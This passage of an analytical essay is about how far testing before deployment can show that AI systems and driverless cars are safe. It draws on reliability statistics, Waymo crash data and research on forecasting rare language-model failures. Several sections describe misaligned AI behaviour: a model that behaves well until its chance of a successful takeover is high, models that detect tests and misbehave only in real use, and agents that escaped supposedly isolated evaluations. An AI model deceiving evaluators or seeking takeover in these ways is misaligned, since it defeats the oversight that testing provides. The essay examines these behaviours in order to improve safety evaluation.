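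A more optimistic view is that goals may generalise at least as well as abilities. Li and colleagues describe a hypothesis of this kind behind Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, that a model that understands the reasons for a rule can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't cover. They compared a bare list of rules with one that added reasons and one that added more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour overall. One model twisted its own rules to justify harm in 20% of cases with the bare list, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. These results support the hypothesis in moderately new situations, but the ship experiments are evidence against relying on explanations alone.

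Others hope that the decisive shift will come in small, observable steps. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring systems in use to catch a wrong goal before it becomes catastrophic, which can work only if the failure appears early enough. A reader commenting on *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that an AI with only a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects stronger rivals later. The attempt would be a warning. But the reader adds that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a significantly new environment.

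Whether gradual progress helps depends on when a badly motivated system would act. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued good behaviour at 0.8. It will behave well until its chance of success passes 80%, so people observing it at 10%, 30% and 60% would see only good behaviour. If different systems value these outcomes differently, or misjudge their chances, some will probably try too early and fail. In that case, gradual progress offers protection, provided that people respond to the failures.

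### Evidence that could separate the two sides

The critiques that 80,000 Hours lists include *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The title raises a fair question about what could count as evidence against the pessimists, given that every safe test happens Before.

Many features of the world, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training. In 2022, Shah and colleagues proposed varying these features one at a time, recording what fraction of the changes make a system pursue the wrong goal, and checking whether that fraction rises or falls as systems become more capable. A steady fall would support the view that goals generalise along with abilities. A rise, or sudden failures after a long run of good results, would support Yudkowsky and Soares. The tests would have to allow for evaluation awareness, since a model may behave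 well only because it can tell it is being tested.

Advance predictions would be stronger evidence. A theory built on weaker systems would start to meet the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set for a first attempt if it kept correctly forecasting the goals of stronger systems in kinds of situation it had not been fitted to. For language models, such forecasts are still rough. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) tried to predict how training a model on one of 66 values would change its behaviour on the others. Predictions from the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual changes, and the best predictions from the model's internal activity reached 0.45. That is a large improvement, but most engineers would want much better predictions before relying on them when they have only one attempt.

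## What testing before deployment can establish

Engineers who can't predict a system's behaviour from theory have to test it. The easiest result to interpret is a clean record, meaning n tests without a failure. Suppose each test is an independent draw from the environment family, and the system fails each one with probability p. The probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

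$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes all n of its tests, 3/n is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a system that fails more often than that has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. At that rate, 10 million uses would include about 3,000 failures.

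The bound covers only the tested family. If a share q of real use lies outside it, the system might fail every time there, and the bound becomes

$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n}+q$$

With n = 10,000 and q = 0.1%, this is about 0.13%, or 13,000 failures in 10 million uses. A hundred times as many tests of the same kind would reduce it to just over 0.1%, but no number of such tests could reduce it below 0.1%. To reduce it further, the company has to test other kinds of situation or restrict where people use the system.

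The calculation also assumes that engineers test one fixed system once. If they test 20 versions that all fail at a rate of exactly 3/n, the chance that at least one passes all n tests is 64%. Repairing a system also violates the assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Most of the evidence for a repaired program therefore has to come from tests after the repair.

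### Failure rates too low to measure

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software whose failure can kill people. The most frequently quoted requirement, for civil airliners, was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

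They asked what someone should believe after t₀ hours of testing without a failure. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of getting through another t hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should be 99% confident that the next ten hours will also be free of failure, 50% confident about the next thousand, and about 0.1% confident about the next million. To have an even chance of a billion further hours without failure, the observer must first see a billion such hours. Strong prior beliefs can replace some of this testing. But in one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that already.

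Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails, so observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

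Testers usually fix the faults they find, so a program improves during testing, but more and more slowly. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early and get fixed, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

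Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the required testing time falls from a million years to about 16 months. This is encouraging for language models, since a developer can run many copies at once and ask them millions of questions. But somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

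Evidence other than testing gives only limited assurance. Suppose a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in ten projects out of ten. Someone who began with no opinion of the method would give the eleventh project an 11/12, or 92%, chance of success, assuming it resembles the first ten. A company can also have two teams write separate programs and use each to check the other. Experiments show that this helps, but much less than it would if the programs failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. If 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and nowhere else, each fails on 0.5% of inputs. Both fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times the rate expected if they failed independently. A mathematical proof can rule out some errors, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may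 not match the real ones.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody knew how to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the main international standard for safety-related electronics, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

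Some products are very reliable. American telephone switches, for example, reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from years of use, and could not have shown it before deployment.

### Driverless miles, forecast and driven

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the fleet's death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred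 cars.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough evidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths before release.

Companies have since driven many miles, mostly with paying passengers. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That is close to RAND's 275 million, but the RAND figure requires a record with no deaths. *Data*, an article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The death rate for human drivers includes such deaths regardless of fault. Even if this were the only death, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the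 human rate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

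These are the company's own calculations, but IIHS, the American insurers' research institute, found something similar. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. These are averages across cities, and in Austin, according to Clubic, Waymo's cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers.

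A driverless fleet can gather convincing evidence about fairly common harms in the cities and on the kinds of street where it has driven, but that evidence is nearly useless for assessing the risk of events that affect the whole fleet at once. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reported on the company's latest figures on 16 December 2025. The San Francisco power cut happened four days later, and nobody could have predicted from crash rates per mile that the queue for remote help would overflow.

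For a city-wide event, a year in one city counts as roughly one test. Suppose a company has operated for five years in each of five cities without a serious fleet-wide failure. With 25 city-years, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of such a failure per city per year, even if the cars have covered a billion miles.

### Forecasts from near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get a harmless answer 999 times and a harmful one once. The researchers call the probability of the harmful answer the query's elicitation probability.

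1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query. This is possible by sampling many answers, or more cheaply by calculating how probable the model makes one particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to larger n, and convert the score back to find Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches.

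The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight. The logarithm of Q(n) then shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the best query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, and the best in 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. The base-10 logarithm rises from −4 to −3, so the factor is three quarters. The remaining rows of the table follow from this factor.

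| Number of queries | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest elicitation probability | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% | forecast |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, and would have had no reason to expect a query that produces a failure one time in 20.

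Many small probabilities can also add up. If a model receives one answer's worth of risk from each query i, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the overall risk was high even where no single query was likely to produce the harmful answer.

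"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests its forecasts on requests to four Claude models for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given query produces the information) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the result for 90,000. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

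A second experiment tested whether any ordinary instructions from companies, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would make a model choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model's answers to them may not match what it does in longer tasks.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but even an estimate that rough would often help a developer decide whether to release a model. The greater weakness is the assumption that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not study what happens when it fails. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of about a thousand, though they expect the method to extend further.

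The forecast can also go wrong within a single distribution if the distribution mixes different kinds of query. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a special kind that gets a harmful answer 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one. The line fitted to the other queries would predict that the highest probability of a harmful answer among a million queries is about 5%, but about 20 of the million would have a probability of 90%. Someone trying to misuse the model would also stop sending the queries that fail and send more of the ones that work.

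### Models that tie on the test set

The methods described so far estimate how often a system fails in situations like those in the test. Engineers can also choose tests in which patterns in the training data no longer hold.

Suppose that every traffic light in the recordings from Phoenix and Los Angeles is vertical, with the red lamp at the top. A policy that stops for a red lamp and a policy that stops when the top lamp is lit get the same score on the test set, and chance factors in training, such as the network's random starting values, may decide which one the company gets. Only the first policy works in a town where the lights are mounted sideways. Researchers have called this problem underspecification since 2020, because the training data and the test set together do not specify which of several equally accurate models training will produce.

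A few pictures of sideways traffic lights would easily distinguish the two policies, which is the best argument for stress tests. Many benchmarks never include cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer, so they can't distinguish such policies. But the engineer has to think of testing sideways lights, and two policies that agree on those may still differ on something else, such as a red lamp covered by snow.

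Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what a model's success on such tests would guarantee. They consider tests that change one thing which shouldn't matter and check whether the prediction moves. For example, a program that judges restaurant reviews should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same rating. Let Z be the thing that shouldn't matter, and X(z) the input we would have seen if Z had been z with everything else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

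$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\qquad\text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Nobody can fully check whether a predictor is invariant, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. Which pattern applies depends on what causes what.

A test that suits one problem may penalise the better model in another. When a program guesses a film's star rating from the text of a review, the reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the film's genre shouldn't matter. Among reviews with the same star rating, the program's guesses should then have the same distribution for every genre. A stricter rule would require the same distribution for every genre across all reviews. That rule would be a mistake if, say, 70% of the comedies but only 40% of the romances in the data got good ratings, because a program that guessed every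 rating correctly would break it. The stricter rule can be right in other problems, where the text influences the label.

"Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations" proves a theorem about two domains that have the same causal graph and label frequencies, and differ only in hidden common causes or in how the data were selected. Under some further conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in the first domain also has the lowest error of any invariant predictor in the second. This is useful for mechanism-preserving shifts, but it doesn't guarantee that the error will be low, and it doesn't apply to new causes or new actors. Invariance can also discard useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer and more helpful reviews everywhere, a program that ignores every effect of enthusiasm will predict helpfulness less accurately than it could.

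The word "stress" comes from engineering, where one severe test covers many milder ones because a bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 20. Software lacks this guarantee. Littlewood and Strigini point out that it usually fails on particular combinations of events, and that no single quantity measures how hard a situation is. A driving policy might cope with a road completely covered in snow by following the tracks of other cars, but fail on a light dusting that hides only the lane markings.

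### Searches that find nothing

An engineer who can't list the dangerous situations can search for them by hiring people to attack the system or by running a program that looks for inputs that make the system fail. If the search finds a failure, anyone can repeat it, so the result is hard to dispute. The failure may still be unimportant because, as Jones and colleagues note, an optimising program can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice.

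A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious fault, and that a search would find such a fault with probability s. After an unsuccessful search, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s)+0.5}=\frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

If s is 95%, the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. If s is 10%, it falls only to 47%. The report, "we searched for a month and found nothing", is compatible with either number.

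There is some reason to expect s to be low for the faults that matter most. Jones and colleagues note that a search program can miss a behaviour by searching the wrong kind of input, or by getting stuck on a fairly good attack and never finding the best one. The defended Go programs, for example, still lost to new attackers.

Evaluators can estimate s by planting faults in a copy of the system and counting how many the searchers find. If they find 19 out of 20, their failure to find any in the real system is stronger evidence that it has none. However, planted faults are ones that somebody thought of, and the searchers may be much worse at finding faults that nobody thought of.

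Using independent evaluators helps with a different problem, the risk that developers train on the test. The firewall in SAIL-ON kept agent developers from knowing which novelties were coming. But good novelties take a lot of work to make, so there are usually few of them. By the exact version of the 3/n bound, an agent that copes with 20 out of 20 may still fail on up to 14% of novelties of the sort those evaluators tend to invent. The bound doesn't cover other sorts of novelty.

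### When the test is an environment of its own

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a reliability figure describes a program in a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and they knew of no way to predict its reliability at one site from its reliability at another. A test is also an environment, and a system that can distinguish testing from real use may behave differently when tested.

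A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because its behaviour depends on the text it receives and a test can contain signs of being one, such as an invented company and an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave. Most machines don't have this problem. Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by showing a model records of tests and of real use and asking it which are which. They can report the result as an AUROC, as for novelty detectors. A high value shows that the model can tell the two apart when asked. To find out whether this affects its behaviour, researchers have to give it the same task with and without the signs of a test.

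A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system misbehaves in a share v of the situations that it classifies as real, and never in those that it classifies as tests. It recognises a test with probability d, and mistakes real use for a test with probability s. Then

$$\text{failure rate in tests}=(1-d)\,v\qquad\qquad\text{failure rate in use}=(1-s)\,v$$

With v = 0.1%, d = 90% and s = 10%, the system fails in 0.01% of tests and 0.09% of real uses. Ten thousand tests would produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. If they produced none, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.03%, a third of the true rate in use. If we knew d, we could correct the bound by dividing it by 1 − d, which gives 0.3%. As d approaches 100%, the corrected bound becomes too high to be useful, and running more tests doesn't solve this.

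One remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. Since late 2025, OpenAI has built tests from production traffic, the records of how people use its models. Engineers take a real conversation up to some point, let the new model write the next reply, and check what it does. Because the conversation was real, it contains few signs of a test. The method also removes much of the difference between test queries and real ones, which Jones and colleagues had to assume did not exist.

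Testing a new model on recorded traffic from an old one works less well for agents that act over many steps. The record shows how files and websites responded to the old model's actions, so if the new model acts differently, engineers have to simulate the response. If the simulation is unrealistic, the model may detect that it is being tested. The recorded traffic also comes from people who knew what the old model could do. If the new model can do more, people will bring it tasks that are not in the record, and the developer has the least experience of how it behaves on those tasks.

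Engineers also rely on the test environment to contain whatever happens inside it. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that AI agents had reached real computer systems from evaluations the developers had assumed were isolated. Such cases undermine the usual reason for testing first, which is that a failure in a test hurts nobody. If an agent damages a real system while treating it as part of an exercise, we also can't easily infer from this what it would do when given ordinary work.

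The claim that an agent is isolated therefore also needs evidence. A hundred evaluations without an escape are compatible with an escape rate as high as 3%. That bound assumes that the next agent is no better at escaping than those already tested, which is a poor assumption when the evaluation is meant to find out what a more capable agent can do.

### Release in stages

No test before release covers everything, so developers often keep testing afterwards by releasing a system to a few users first and then to more. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, treat this as a trade-off in which accepting smaller risks early may bring larger safety gains later, because the technology improves with use.

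Real use avoids some of the problems with tests, because nobody has to guess how to make the situations look realistic. Jones and colleagues suggest that a language model's developer can also track the highest elicitation probability seen so far, update the forecast with each day's queries, and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This would catch a slow change in what people ask, which a forecast made before release would miss.

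Monitoring can also lead a company to withdraw part of a service before a serious accident happens. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. If a company can tell which type of road is the problem, it can withdraw from that type and keep the rest of the service running.

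Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough guide to how large each stage should be for someone with no other information. If the first stage ran for t₀ hours without a failure, a second stage of the same length has a 50% chance of also running without a failure. A second stage ten times as long has a 1 in 11 chance. So a company that multiplies its fleet by ten after every failure-free stage should expect failures in most stages, unless it has other grounds for confidence. That may be acceptable if each failure is as minor as a scraped bumper and engineers fix the cause before the next stage.

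Some failures, such as an overloaded queue for remote help, can't show up in a small rollout stage, however long it lasts. Others depend on rare events. If a city has a major earthquake once in 30 years on average, a one-month trial has about a 0.3% chance of including one, however many cars it involves. After the power cut, Axios pointed out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire. A company can rehearse such events with parked cars and simulated requests for help, but it is then relying again on tests done before the event.

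Monitoring also depends on collecting the right data. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large-scale expansion of driverless cars. In the same article, the safety researcher Phil Koopman complains that summary figures can play down unusual cases and traffic jams, the kind of evidence that would have been useful before December 2025.

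The hardest case is a system whose very first failure could be extremely expensive. If a product has had 10 million uses without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is three in 10 million. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the expected cost could still be as high as $3,000 per use. For a chatbot that earns a few cents per use, this record is far too short to justify the risk, and few products ever accumulate a longer one.

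Staged release works by letting small failures happen and learning from them. It gives no warning of a failure that no smaller ones precede, such as a false lane marking that every car obeys on the same night, or an agent that behaves well until misbehaving is likely to succeed. In San Francisco, Waymo was able to respond by telling its cars to park and returning them to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. That was possible because the cars still followed instructions and the damage was mostly delay. For each serious failure she can imagine, an engineer planning a release could ask whether anyone could still stop and withdraw the system afterwards, and keep it out of situations where no one could.
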